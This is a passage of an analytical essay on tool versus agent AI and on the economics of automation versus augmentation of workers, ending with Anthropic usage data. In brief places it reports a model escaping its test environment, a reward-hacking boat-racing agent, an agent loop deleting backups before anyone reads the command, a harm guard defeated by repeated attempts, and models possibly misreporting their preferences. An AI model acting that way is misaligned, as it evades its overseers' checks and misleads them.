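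This is one part of a larger proposal that Drexler calls comprehensive AI services. Separate systems could each do one job that people want done, such as a translation, a bridge design or a diagnosis, and then stop. Designing new AI systems would be another service, so AI could speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. Together the services could do everything an AGI could, and Drexler concludes that a single all-purpose agent would add risk but no compelling value. He expects traders and armies to hand fast tactical decisions to machines, but sees less reason to hand over strategic decisions, where speed matters less and people can weigh the advice.

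Drexler acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between services and agents, and that a good enough set of services would make a dangerous agent easier to build. He thinks someone will probably build one unless others prevent it.

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposed a stricter separation with a group of colleagues. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain the available data and another that uses the theories to answer questions. Each answer is a probability:

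P(answer | *D*) = Σ P(answer | *T*) × P(*T* | *D*)

Here *D* is the data and *T* is a theory, and the sum covers all the theories under consideration. Suppose a drug might work in one of two ways. Given the data, the first theory has a probability of 70% and the second 30%. Under the first, 80% of patients recover, and under the second, 20% do. The system answers 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, and stops. An agent with the goal of curing patients would then choose whether to order a trial, buy the drug or try to persuade a doctor, based on what it expected each to achieve.

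The proposal also changes how the system treats human writing. A chatbot learns to continue text as people would, and may pick up their aims and their habit of deceiving one another. Scientist AI would treat a sentence as evidence about why someone wrote it, without assuming the sentence is true.

Some predictions change what they predict. For example, a forecast of a bank run can cause one. A system rewarded for forecasts that come true could learn to make them come true, so Bengio's group wants the system to learn the probabilities that follow from its data, with no reward for how events turn out. Nobody yet knows whether a very capable system trained this way would stay free of goals.

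Bengio's group also proposes using Scientist AI to guard agents. Before an agent acts, the guard estimates the probability that the action causes serious harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a set limit. Repeated attempts weaken this protection. If the guard wrongly passes 1% of harmful actions and an agent can submit a hundred different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. The guard would therefore have to be very accurate, or shut the agent down after a few refusals.

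### Why tools become agents

Karnofsky, Drexler and Bengio describe systems that people could build. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, Gwern Branwen argues that people will not stick to them, because agents are more useful and better at learning.

Agents are more useful partly because they don't have to wait for a person. If an AI takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes ten to review it, making the AI ten times as fast cuts the total only from twenty minutes to eleven. Even an instant AI would only halve the time. As the AI gets faster, the review takes up a larger share of the total, and a company gains more by removing it. Branwen adds that people seldom want advice for its own sake. A driver who asks Google Maps for a route wants to get to the destination, and would often prefer a car that drove there by itself.

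The less obvious argument, about learning, is that a system may need far fewer examples if it can choose them. Suppose it has to find the melting point of a material to the nearest degree, somewhere between 0 and 1,000. If it is given the results of experiments at random temperatures, it needs roughly a thousand. If it can choose the temperatures, it starts at 500, checks whether the material melted, and halves the range each time, so ten experiments are enough. In problems of this kind, reducing the error to *ε* takes about 1/*ε* random examples but only about log(1/*ε*) chosen ones.

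Branwen finds the same advantage throughout AI. Systems do better when they can choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute and which examples to train on. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict people's moves. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it try positions that had not come up in human games. An agent can also choose only to answer questions, so given enough training it should never do worse than a tool.

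But several of these choices happen inside the computer. A language model that concentrates on one part of a sentence is not acting in the world, and AlphaGo could play millions of games against itself and then only advise a human player. The argument about learning shows that strong AI will make many choices while it learns and computes, but a tool could make those choices too. The argument supports agents in the ordinary sense only where the valuable data come from acting on the world, as when a robot learns to grip.

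Language models also learned by predicting a fixed collection of text they did not choose, and they became much more capable than Branwen's argument would suggest. Since 2024 companies have added a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever worked. This is closer to what Branwen expected. He had thought the danger of planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

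*Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool AI could become an agent even without competitors. A user asks the tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the user has. The best plan may therefore be to let the AI pursue the goal, and a user who trusts the tool will turn it into an agent.

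### From answering questions to operating software

Engineers can make this switch with a short program. A language model takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, an engineer writes a loop around it:

1. The program sends the model a goal, a list of commands it may use, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model produces text that names one of the commands.
3. The program runs the command and adds the result to the record.
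4. The program returns to the first step, until the model reports that the job is done or a limit on time or money runs out.

Suppose the goal is to repair a website that has stopped working. The model first outputs a command to open the error log. The program runs the command and sends back the log, which shows that the disk is full. The model then outputs a command to list the largest files, and after that one to delete old backups. In the loop, the program deletes the backups before anyone has read the command. If a question-answering model had given the same advice, a person could have chosen whether to type the commands or keep the backups.

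The model can be the same in both cases. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out, but this means they can join the two just as easily. People were connecting GPT-3 to a computer's command line within weeks of OpenAI opening access to it in June 2020. Engineers can also make the program wait for a person's approval between the second and third steps, but a user who finds the requests tiresome can often turn them off.

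Early models gave poor results when run in a loop, because they lost track of their goals and repeated their mistakes. Companies now train models for the loop, which makes them much better at long tasks. A developer who wanted to sell only tools could skip that training. This would be a more durable choice than leaving out the loop, because the loop is a short program that customers can write more easily than they can retrain a model.

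### How the predictions turned out

In 2023 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked which side had been right so far. One reader thought both had done badly, because AI had become more general than the tool camp expected but was still "extremely non-agentic". Another, who saw agents as the default path, promised to admit a serious error if, five years later, the most general systems were still basically autocomplete and could not take long series of actions without people.

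The work that OpenAI's researchers now hand to agents proved the second reader right after about three years. Karnofsky had once thought that the distinction between tools and agents might explain why AI experts were not worried, but in 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he now works at Anthropic, which sells agents.

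Drexler's predictions were partly right. He expected pressure for efficiency to remove abilities that a system did not need, and wrote that "an efficient text-translation system will never plan a vehicle path". Companies instead train a few very general models and use the same one to translate, write software and plan. But much else about how companies build and use AI resembles his description. Developers do most of the training before release, on pooled data, and customers run many temporary copies that each work on a limited task. Companies also use some AI systems to check the work of other systems.

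The spread of agents confirms only part of Ngo's second premise. The systems are autonomous for hours at a time, but they mostly work on goals that people give them and stop when the task ends. Evidence that they have large-scale goals of their own is much weaker. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training for effectiveness makes systems more driven whether or not engineers want this. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. It showed surprising initiative, but it did so to complete the task its testers had set.

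Yudkowsky and Soares also say that companies are trying to build agents because customers want them. If so, the spread of agents doesn't show whether tools would have become agents against their makers' wishes, since hardly any leading company tried to stop at tools. As with looms and machine tools, two designs were available and developers mostly chose one. Hundreds of millions of people still use chatbots as tools, mainly to ask questions. Aguirre's proposed limits on AI would forbid some of the combinations that companies chose, but whether any country could keep such limits while others refused depends on competition.

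### Tool or creature

Some people in the industry think the word "tool" is already wrong. In October 2025, Clark told a conference in Berkeley that AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He compared the public to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but with AI, Clark said, the light reveals real creatures.

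Clark's main reason was that engineers grow AI systems more than they make them. They set up the conditions for training, and the resulting system is more complicated than anything they could have designed. He also pointed out that Anthropic's newest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes acted as though it were aware of being a tool, and that AI was beginning to write parts of the systems used to train its successors. He said his view held whether or not AI is conscious, because nobody could fully explain or predict what was happening inside the systems.

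His most vivid example is a narrow program that hardly fits the word "creature". In 2016 Clark and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, described how OpenAI had trained it to play a boat-racing game. The program was rewarded for its score, and it learned to circle endlessly through the same targets, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more than finishing the race. If such a simple system can persist in the wrong goal, people have reason to be careful with AI, whatever they call it.

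Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre, uses similar language, mostly about future AI. He wrote in *Time* in 2023 that people may soon have to share the planet with more intelligent minds that care less about us than we cared about mammoths. Clark went further by using such language about products already on sale.

The choice of word may also affect the systems, because companies train models in how to describe themselves. David Dalrymple, who has led an AI safety programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, said on the podcast *Your Undivided Attention* that training models to present themselves as tools with no internal states is "training them to lie to us and lie to themselves". He argued that such capable systems must have developed some opinions that differ from the average person's. He called OpenAI's GPT-5.2 extremely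 deceptive in claiming to have no preferences. He thought models were more trustworthy when trained as Anthropic trains Claude, with a long document describing the character and values it should have.

A comparison of two companies' models is weak evidence for this, because the models also differ in their data and nearly everything else about their training. Dalrymple's argument also assumes that the denials are false. If "preference" means a conscious wish, nobody knows how to check. If it means a steady tendency to choose some things over others, researchers can offer a model many choices and compare what it chooses with what it says about itself. A model that reliably avoids certain tasks but reports having no preferences is giving a false answer, and training that rewards this answer may well teach it to give other false answers. But a company could make the opposite mistake and train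 a model to claim feelings it does not have.

Other critics worry more about users. In a Common Sense Media survey, about one in three American teenagers said they had turned to AI instead of a person for a serious conversation. People who teach healthy technology habits find that the word "tool" helps users keep AI from replacing friends and family, and they want to keep the word however companies train the models. Dalrymple replies that the word leaves people unprepared because creatures, unlike tools, lie. But teachers could warn users about false answers without calling AI a creature, much as drivers learn not to trust a faulty fuel gauge.

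A company could accept Dalrymple's point about honesty and still build tools, because how a model describes itself and what it is allowed to do are separate decisions. The company could require a person to approve every command run by a model that talks about its preferences, or let a model that calls itself a tool work unsupervised for a whole day.

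## The economics of replacing and empowering workers, 2018–2026

Economists mostly set aside whether AI is a tool or a second species, because a worker whose job goes to an AI system loses the same pay either way. They ask which tasks machines do, which tasks people still do, and who gets the income. Much of the economic case for steering AI towards helping workers rests on a model that Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University published in 2018. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they used it to explain seventy years of American pay.

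### Tasks and the labour share

Making a shirt takes a series of tasks, including design, spinning, weaving, accounting and sales, and a firm can use people or machines for each. Acemoglu and Restrepo line the tasks up so that those at which people have the greatest advantage over machines come last. The line runs from *N* − 1 to *N*, and machines do every task up to a point *I*. In the simplest version of the model, where each task always takes the same share of spending, the labour share (the part of income that goes to workers) is

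labour share = *N* − *I*

Automation raises *I*, so the labour share falls. A new task for people raises *N*, so the share rises. What workers earn altogether is

total pay = output × labour share

Automation therefore has two opposing effects on total pay. Firms adopt machines because they are cheaper, which raises output, but workers then get a smaller share of that output.

Suppose people do six of ten equally weighted tasks and earn 60% of income. If output is 100, their total pay is 60. Automating one of the six tasks cuts their share to 50%, so output must rise by 20%, to 120, to keep total pay at 60. If a new task for people then replaces one done by machines, their share returns to 60% and total pay rises to 72, even if output stays at 120.

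A 20% rise in output is a lot to expect from automating one task in ten. The size of the rise depends on how much cheaper the machine is. The table assumes constant wages and machine prices, and measures pay by what it can buy.

| Cost of the machine, compared with people | Output | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | +1% | −16% |
| Half | +7% | −11% |
| About a sixth | +20% | No change |
| A tenth | +26% | +5% |

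A machine can harm workers most when it is only slightly cheaper than they are. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies". One of their examples is automated customer service, which replaced human staff but is generally considered poor, so it probably saved little. A highly productive machine takes over the same task but raises incomes, and people spend some of the extra money on work that humans still do.

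### Before and after 1987

Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of tasks to machines displacement and the gain from new tasks reinstatement. They estimated how much each changed total American pay per capita.

| Average change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Total pay per head | +2.5% | +1.33% |

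New tasks made up almost exactly for automated ones in the forty years before 1987, but for only half of them after that. Manufacturing did worst, with displacement of about 1.1% a year.

Slower productivity growth reduced pay growth more than the loss of tasks did, though. Growth in total pay fell by nearly 1.2 percentage points between the two periods. Productivity accounts for almost 0.9 points of that and the changing balance of tasks for about 0.3. Acemoglu and Restrepo think the two are connected, because new tasks also raise productivity and so-so automation hardly does.

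These estimates are indirect, because nobody can observe the tasks of a whole economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo took each industry's labour share and removed the changes that wages and the cost of capital could explain. They counted any remaining fall as displacement and any remaining rise as reinstatement. Industries with more robots showed more displacement, and those with more new job titles showed more reinstatement, which is reassuring. But the labour share would also fall if employers gained the power to pay less, and the method could misclassify that fall as automation. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* argues that power is the cause of slow wage growth and that technology has little to do with it. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that such changes could distort their figures, so the estimates cannot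 settle that dispute.

A later study that Acemoglu co-wrote also puts the turning point in 1987. According to Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, in industries that adopted automation, displacement was 17% of jobs and reinstatement 19% in 1947–87, compared with 16% and 10% in 1987–2016. The second period was eleven years shorter, so annual displacement rose from about 0.43% of jobs to 0.55%, while annual reinstatement fell from about 0.48% to 0.34%. On this measure, faster automation and the shortage of new work contributed about equally to the change.

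### New work since 1940

More direct evidence about new tasks comes from the job titles that people write on census forms. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of about 30,000 titles and adds a new one once enough people report it. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions and estimated that roughly six in ten American workers in 2018 had job specialties added since 1940.

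That figure is approximate, because the Bureau does not count how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that if half of an occupation's titles were new, half of its workers held them. They tested this on the full records of the 1940 census and found that occupations with more new titles had more people in those titles, but less than proportionally, so six in ten may be too high. A new title can also describe old work, as with wine waiters, who worked in restaurants long before 2010.

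Autor and colleagues also sorted American patents by their likely effect on each occupation. They counted a patent as automation if its text resembled a description of what workers do, and as augmentation if it resembled the job titles, which describe what an occupation produces. An automatic mail-processing machine counted as automation for mail handlers, and a method of strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation for nail technicians. The same occupations tended to receive both kinds of patent, but employment and total pay grew with augmentation and shrank with automation. The result held when they used only the variation that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which makes it less likely that growing occupations were just attracting helpful inventions.

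This is good evidence that the kind of technology affects workers, as well as the amount. It is weaker evidence that anyone can choose the kind, because Autor and colleagues classified the patents long after the inventors filed them.

New work also doesn't necessarily go to the people who lost the old work. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was middle-paid factory and office work. Since then it has mostly been in well-paid professions, which often require a degree, and in low-paid services.

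### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its answers from a human's. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that AI researchers have pursued imitation ever since, and that success could leave most people powerless. Employers who need their workers have to pay them properly and listen to them. Workers lose that leverage once a machine can do everything they do. A government could tax the machines' owners and share out the money, but the people receiving it could do little to stop a later government from taking it away. Brynjolfsson's trap is that people who lose their economic power also lose the political power they would need to get it back.

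Workers have leverage partly because employers cannot own the knowledge in their heads. But companies can buy and copy software that contains the same knowledge, and a few companies can come to control it.

Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation creates less wealth than augmentation. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago. The Greeks would have had endless leisure, but they would still have used clay pots and treated illness with bloodletting. Their living standards and health would have been far below today's, because most of the value created since then has come from goods and services that did not yet exist. The story assumes that machines can copy existing jobs but can't invent anything. AI agents now help to solve open problems in mathematics, and a machine that could also do an inventor's job might have given the Greeks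 antibiotics. The argument about bargaining power doesn't depend on the story, and is stronger if machines can invent.

He thinks several groups have too much reason to automate. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know those abilities are achievable. Managers can swap a machine into a familiar task and measure the saving, whereas inventing a new service means reorganising the firm. The US tax system also favours income from capital. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains, and a firm with no employees pays no payroll tax.

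Brynjolfsson concedes in a note that distinguishing technologies that complement workers from those that replace them "can be trickier in practice" than in theory. He therefore prefers broad measures, such as training and fairer taxes, to rules that require or forbid particular technologies.

### Three aids for aircraft mechanics

Three MIT economists, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), tried to make the distinction that Brynjolfsson had found tricky. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* defines a technology as pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. In their account, expertise is valuable when somebody needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards need at most a few days of training and earn about $40,000 a year, while controllers need several years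 of training and earn about $145,000.

The paper describes three hypothetical AI aids for aircraft mechanics, who need specialised training and earned a median of $79,000 in the United States in 2024.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses a camera on a hard hat to give the wearer instructions. It makes maintenance so simple that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it, so airlines would have no reason to keep paying for a mechanic's expertise. Its developers hope to replace the wearer with a robot.

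A trained mechanic sends the AMT Assistant photographs, notes and data from the aircraft. It suggests tests and repairs, fills in the paperwork and sets practice problems. Mechanics can then deal with rarer and harder faults. Beginners also become experts sooner, which is good for them but gives experienced mechanics more competition.

AMT Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. The work is new and growing, and hardly anyone does it yet, so the mechanics who move into it don't push down anyone else's pay.

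Acemoglu and colleagues fit these aids into a list of five types of technology, which they illustrate mostly with electrical work.

| Type | Example | Value of expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper | Uncertain | Little change | Uncertain |
| Capital-augmenting | Faster electric cable stripper | Uncertain | Little change | Uncertain |
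| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Clip-on meter for blood oxygen | Rises for newcomers, may fall for others | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| New-task | Fibre-optic cable | Rises | Rises | Yes |

Better tools don't necessarily benefit the people who use them. If electric strippers let electricians install twice as much cable, but competition then cuts the price per metre by 60%, the electricians' revenue falls by 20%. An oxygen meter lets a medical technician do a test that used to require a blood sample, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse. This makes the technician more valuable and some of the laboratory's work unnecessary.

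Acemoglu and colleagues call only new-task technology "unambiguously pro-worker". Fibre-optic networks, for example, created work for people who could plan and maintain them, a skill nobody had earned a living from before. The Automator is plain automation, the Assistant is part new-task and part levelling, and only Liftoff is clearly new-task. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that Liftoff may be rare, and that its first graduates may one day resent a Liftoff II that trains their competitors faster.

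New jobs do not necessarily empower workers, either. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that this work pays little because it needs little expertise, and that automation now threatens it. Brynjolfsson presents Amazon as a success for augmentation because it reinvented the bookshop instead of replacing cashiers with robots. It may well have been a success for customers, but it was much less of one for warehouse workers.

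One of the paper's real examples of pro-worker AI does not meet the paper's own strict standard. A Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot that converts speech to text and back, so couriers with impaired hearing could talk to customers. Their reviews had been worse than other couriers', and the gap closed. By Acemoglu and colleagues' definitions, the chatbot looks like expertise-levelling, since it lets more people do an existing task and gives other couriers stronger competition. Most people would still call it good for workers, which suggests that a technology can be worth having even if some workers lose from it, as Acemoglu and colleagues agree in principle.

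### Why the market might get it wrong

Acemoglu and colleagues think that firms often don't want to buy pro-worker tools, even ones that make people more productive, partly because managers care about how income is divided as well as how much there is. Suppose a firm produces 100 and its skilled workers can insist on 60, leaving 40 for the owners. A machine reduces output to 95 but lets the owners hire people who will accept 50, so the owners keep 45 even though the firm produces less. General Electric's managers may have had a similar motive when they preferred numerical control to recording their machinists.

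Developers have their own reasons to favour automation. AI companies have already built businesses around selling it, and start-ups often depend on those companies as customers or acquirers. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the ambition to build AGI, which directs talent towards machines that do everything themselves. Acemoglu has called it "the enemy of pro-worker AI", according to MIT Sloan.

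Acemoglu and colleagues have thin evidence that firms neglect pro-worker AI. They describe it as anecdotal and their own judgement as informal. In the paper they blame market failures for "systematic underinvestment", but in the abstract published with the National Bureau of Economic Research they write only that these failures "may lead to underinvestment". An ideology is also not a market failure in the ordinary sense. If investors want to spend their own money on AGI, economists need to show who else this harms.

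Tax is the most convincing of their explanations. Suppose a worker can do a job for $90 and a machine can do it for $100, and taxes add 25% to the cost of the worker but only 5% to the cost of the machine. The worker would then cost the firm $112.50 and the machine $105, so the firm buys the machine even though it uses more resources. Equal tax rates would remove this bias without requiring officials to decide which inventions are good for workers.

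Acemoglu and colleagues make nine proposals, of which tax reform is one. They also want governments to use their position as buyers of health care and education. Public insurance paid about 43% of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023. A law of 2009 used payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic records, and the proportion that had them went from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. A large buyer can evidently speed up the adoption of a technology, but that is easier than making sure the technology raises the value of nurses' skills. Their other proposals are:

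- AI expertise within government
- research grants for tools that work well with people
- prizes for developers
- stricter competition law
- a say for workers in how employers use AI
- legal protection for workers whose expertise firms use to train AI
- looser rules on who may practise an occupation

In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement on AI that Brynjolfsson and three other economists had organised. More than 200 people had signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates. The full text, reprinted in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), calls for institutions to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". It names no policy, which helps explain why people who disagree about most policies could sign it.

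John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, was glad that no policymaker had tried to steer the development of the steam engine. But Parliament did take sides over the machines that steam engines drove when it repealed the laws that protected hand workers. Cochrane's better point is that policymakers might act "before they have any idea what they're doing".

### Gans's objections

The economist Joshua Gans shares the aim of a more equal economy but thinks that nobody, including Acemoglu and colleagues, knows what pro-worker AI is. Under their definition, it expands workers' capabilities and also makes expertise more valuable. But Gans argues that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool giving more people a capability makes that expertise less scarce.

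Gans's best example is schooling. When few people could read and write, those who could earned a premium, which universal education took away. Suppose ten literate people in a town of a hundred earn 100 each and the other ninety earn 20. If everyone then goes to school and earns 40, total pay rises from 2,800 to 4,000 and ninety people double their income, but the original ten lose more than half of theirs. Schooling is expertise-levelling, so it is not unambiguously pro-worker, though hardly anybody would call it bad for workers.

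The first objection is less damaging than it looks, because expertise can become both more common and more valuable if demand for it grows faster than the number of people who have it. Acemoglu and colleagues assume this will happen with spacecraft repair. The example of schooling is harder to answer. They never claim that technologies which fail their test are bad, but a test that schooling fails is a poor guide for a government deciding what to support, because it lets the losses of a few established experts outweigh any gains for everyone else. The proposal to loosen licensing has the same difficulty, since it would bring more competition for doctors, and Gans suggests that doctors would not consider that pro-worker.

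Gans also objects that nobody can predict a technology's effects from its design. Acemoglu and colleagues are helping develop an AI tool that would suggest to teachers how to group their pupils and what to teach each group. They write that schools "might ultimately want to hire more teachers". Gans hopes so too, but notes that the tool might equally let less experienced people teach well, which would make it expertise-levelling. He would rather start by identifying what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution. He sees no clear connection between the nine policies and any such failure.

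*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, takes up Gans's critique and adds that officials lack the knowledge to pick technologies. One of its examples is the cash machine, which people expected to eliminate bank tellers but which led banks to open more branches. Teller numbers fell sharply after 2008, so the example supports AEI's doubts about prediction better than its optimism about jobs.

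These objections weaken the label "pro-worker" more than they weaken the task model. Workers' share of income still depends on the balance between automation and new tasks, and the patent evidence suggests that the two kinds of invention have opposite effects. That doesn't mean a government can tell in advance which kind an invention will be. But Gans is too quick to put tax reform in what he calls a "laundry list". A tax system that taxes labor more heavily than machines has exactly the sort of bias he asks to be shown, and a government can remove that bias without forecasting the effects of any particular tool.

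### One assistant, two employers

Knowing exactly what a tool can do is not enough to predict what will happen to the people who use it. In an August 2026 essay, *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders imagine an AI assistant for doctors. One medical practice might use the time it saves to let doctors listen to patients and explain things properly. Another might give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. Schneier and Sanders conclude that the result depends on market incentives, not technology.

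Acemoglu and colleagues come close to conceding this. One of their examples is Empowerment Companion, an assistant for cleaners developed with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. It breaks each job into steps, explains how to remove a difficult stain, and uses a camera to check that the work is finished. They contrast it with Flex, the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two are technically similar and write that the difference is "intention rather than technology". They cannot say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the Companion to watch the cleaners.

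Simon Johnson, one of the paper's three authors, has said that the outcome depends on what business leaders want to do with AI. He told MIT Sloan that replacing people is "the path of least resistance". Acemoglu raised a related point in September 2026 about AI systems that do not do what people want, asking, "Which humans? Whose objectives?" (quoted in Gans 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). The owners of a medical practice, for example, can have different aims from its doctors.

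Market incentives to replace workers vary. A medical practice with five doctors may keep them all and treat more people if patients want far more appointments than they can get, but it has a much stronger incentive to fire four of them if the number of patients is fixed. Its decision also depends on whether insurers pay for each visit and whether the doctors could resist or find work elsewhere.

Design still limits what an employer can do. An airline that buys the Aviation Maintenance Automator might keep its certified mechanics, but it would have no use for their training. With the AMT Assistant, the airline could let them take on more difficult repairs, or keep fewer of them and work them harder. So a developer can rule out the better outcome but usually can't guarantee it. For instance, the makers of the Companion could keep its camera records from managers, but an employer who wanted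 the records could buy a different product.

### New tasks that AI can also learn

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a new task raises the labour share only if people have an advantage at it. They mention in passing that some new tasks suit machines better. If AI can learn most new work as fast as people can, a field like spacecraft repair might create many new tasks but employ few mechanics.

Acemoglu and colleagues answered in February 2026 that AGI was still distant. They argued that AI was too unreliable to replace most experts but could still help them, since a robot surgeon has to be nearly perfect and a surgeon's aid does not. This defence of collaboration was reasonable, but it depends on AI continuing to make mistakes that people can catch. By October, AI agents were finishing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. Those were computer tasks,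 and physical repairs may take much longer to automate, but the advantage Liftoff relies on could be temporary.

They also answer that it would be foolish to plan as if AGI were certain. That seems right, although training is less worthwhile if there is less time before AGI arrives. If mechanics need two years to learn to repair spacecraft, and robots can do the work five years after the training starts, the mechanics have three years to recover its cost.

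An aid can also help create its own replacement. The AMT Assistant learns from a large collection of repairs by experienced mechanics, and every photograph and note that a mechanic sends could add to it. The developer of an Automator would want the same records. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that firms already train AI on their employees' expert work, so they want the law to give workers more control over how firms use that work. Without such a law, mechanics could bargain for a contract that bars the Assistant's developer from reusing their repair records, but a rival could still collect similar records from an airline whose mechanics had no such contract.

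## How AI is used at work, 2023–2026

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, and since February 2025 Anthropic has published summaries of how people use Claude, called the Anthropic Economic Index. Anthropic uses Claude to match each conversation in a sample to a task on a US government list of occupations, and to label the conversation as automation, augmentation or neither. The Index is direct evidence of whether people ask for automation or augmentation, but it covers only one company's users.

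### Sorting conversations

Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input. This includes what it calls a feedback loop, such as asking for an edited email and then for a more casual version. A conversation counts as augmentation if the user is learning something, working through a task with Claude step by step, or asking for comments on their own work.

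The balance between augmentation and automation in chat has not moved far. In the first report, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) classed 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation. By Anthropic's September 2025 report, automation had risen to about 50%. Augmentation then recovered slightly, to 52% in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

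Businesses can also build Claude into their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model and use the reply without anyone typing. In September 2025, 77% of this use was automation, and Anthropic's January 2026 report found automation still dominant. Part of the difference from chat is unavoidable, because tasks such as monitoring market positions and proposing trades don't involve discussing a draft with someone. Anthropic's March 2026 report found that augmentation had risen slightly in API use too. PPC Land adds that the automated share fell sharply, but attributes this to a change in how workflows were classified, so the drop is poor evidence that businesses had started involving people more.

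### How another study arrived at 79%

Jadhav and Danve (2026) used Anthropic's data in *The AI Skills Shift* and reported that 78.7% of interactions were augmentation. Their figure is much higher than Anthropic's mainly because they counted feedback loops as augmentation, while Anthropic counted them as automation.

| Pattern of use | Share in Jadhav and Danve | Their label | Anthropic's label |
|---|---|---|---|
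| Handing over a whole task | 21.3% | Automation | Automation |
| Feedback loop | 32.5% | Augmentation | Automation |
| Learning | 29.9% | Augmentation | Augmentation |
| Working step by step, or checking the user's work | 16.3% | Augmentation | Augmentation |

Applying Anthropic's rule to the same data would give 53.8% automation. Either rule is defensible, because a single label cannot record both who does the writing and who makes the decision. The person who asks for a more casual email writes none of it, but still judges the result and decides whether to send it.

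The averages may also measure different things. Jadhav and Danve worked from 3,364 tasks and do not say whether they gave common tasks more weight. Suppose people have 91 automated conversations about one task and one augmented conversation about each of nine others. Then 91% of conversations are automation, but 90% of tasks are augmentation. Claude's use is uneven enough for this to matter. In Anthropic's January report, the ten most common of more than 3,000 tasks made up 24% of conversations. Jadhav and Danve also write that Anthropic's earlier research found augmentation ahead by roughly four to one, but the first report found 57% augmentation and 43% automation, which is closer to four to three.

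### From chatting to delegating

The move away from chat matters more than the small changes within it. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report, most use a year earlier was conversational, but sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks that Claude carries out as an agent. The report rates each session from 1 to 5 on how much it left to Claude's judgement, and gives no new overall split between automation and augmentation.

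Sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of task. To produce a blog post, people typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times in chat or Cowork but gave a single prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code users more often choose the most capable models, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its mid-sized model, Sonnet. Product design therefore probably affects how much people delegate, although people who want to delegate may also be more likely to open Claude Code.

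Programmers who use AI agents still seem to make most of the decisions about what to build, but leave most of the choices about the code to the agent. *An Introduction to Agent Engineering* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports on an Anthropic study of about 400,000 coding sessions, in which people made about 70% of the planning decisions and the AI made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. People with deeper expertise also got about five times as much output from a session, which suggests that programmers' knowledge still matters a lot.

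None of these measures shows what happens to jobs. A customer who asks Claude to translate a document may have stopped paying a translator, or may never have paid for one, and both conversations get the same label. An analyst who works through a report with Claude counts as augmented, but if she now does the work of two people, her employer may not replace a colleague who leaves.

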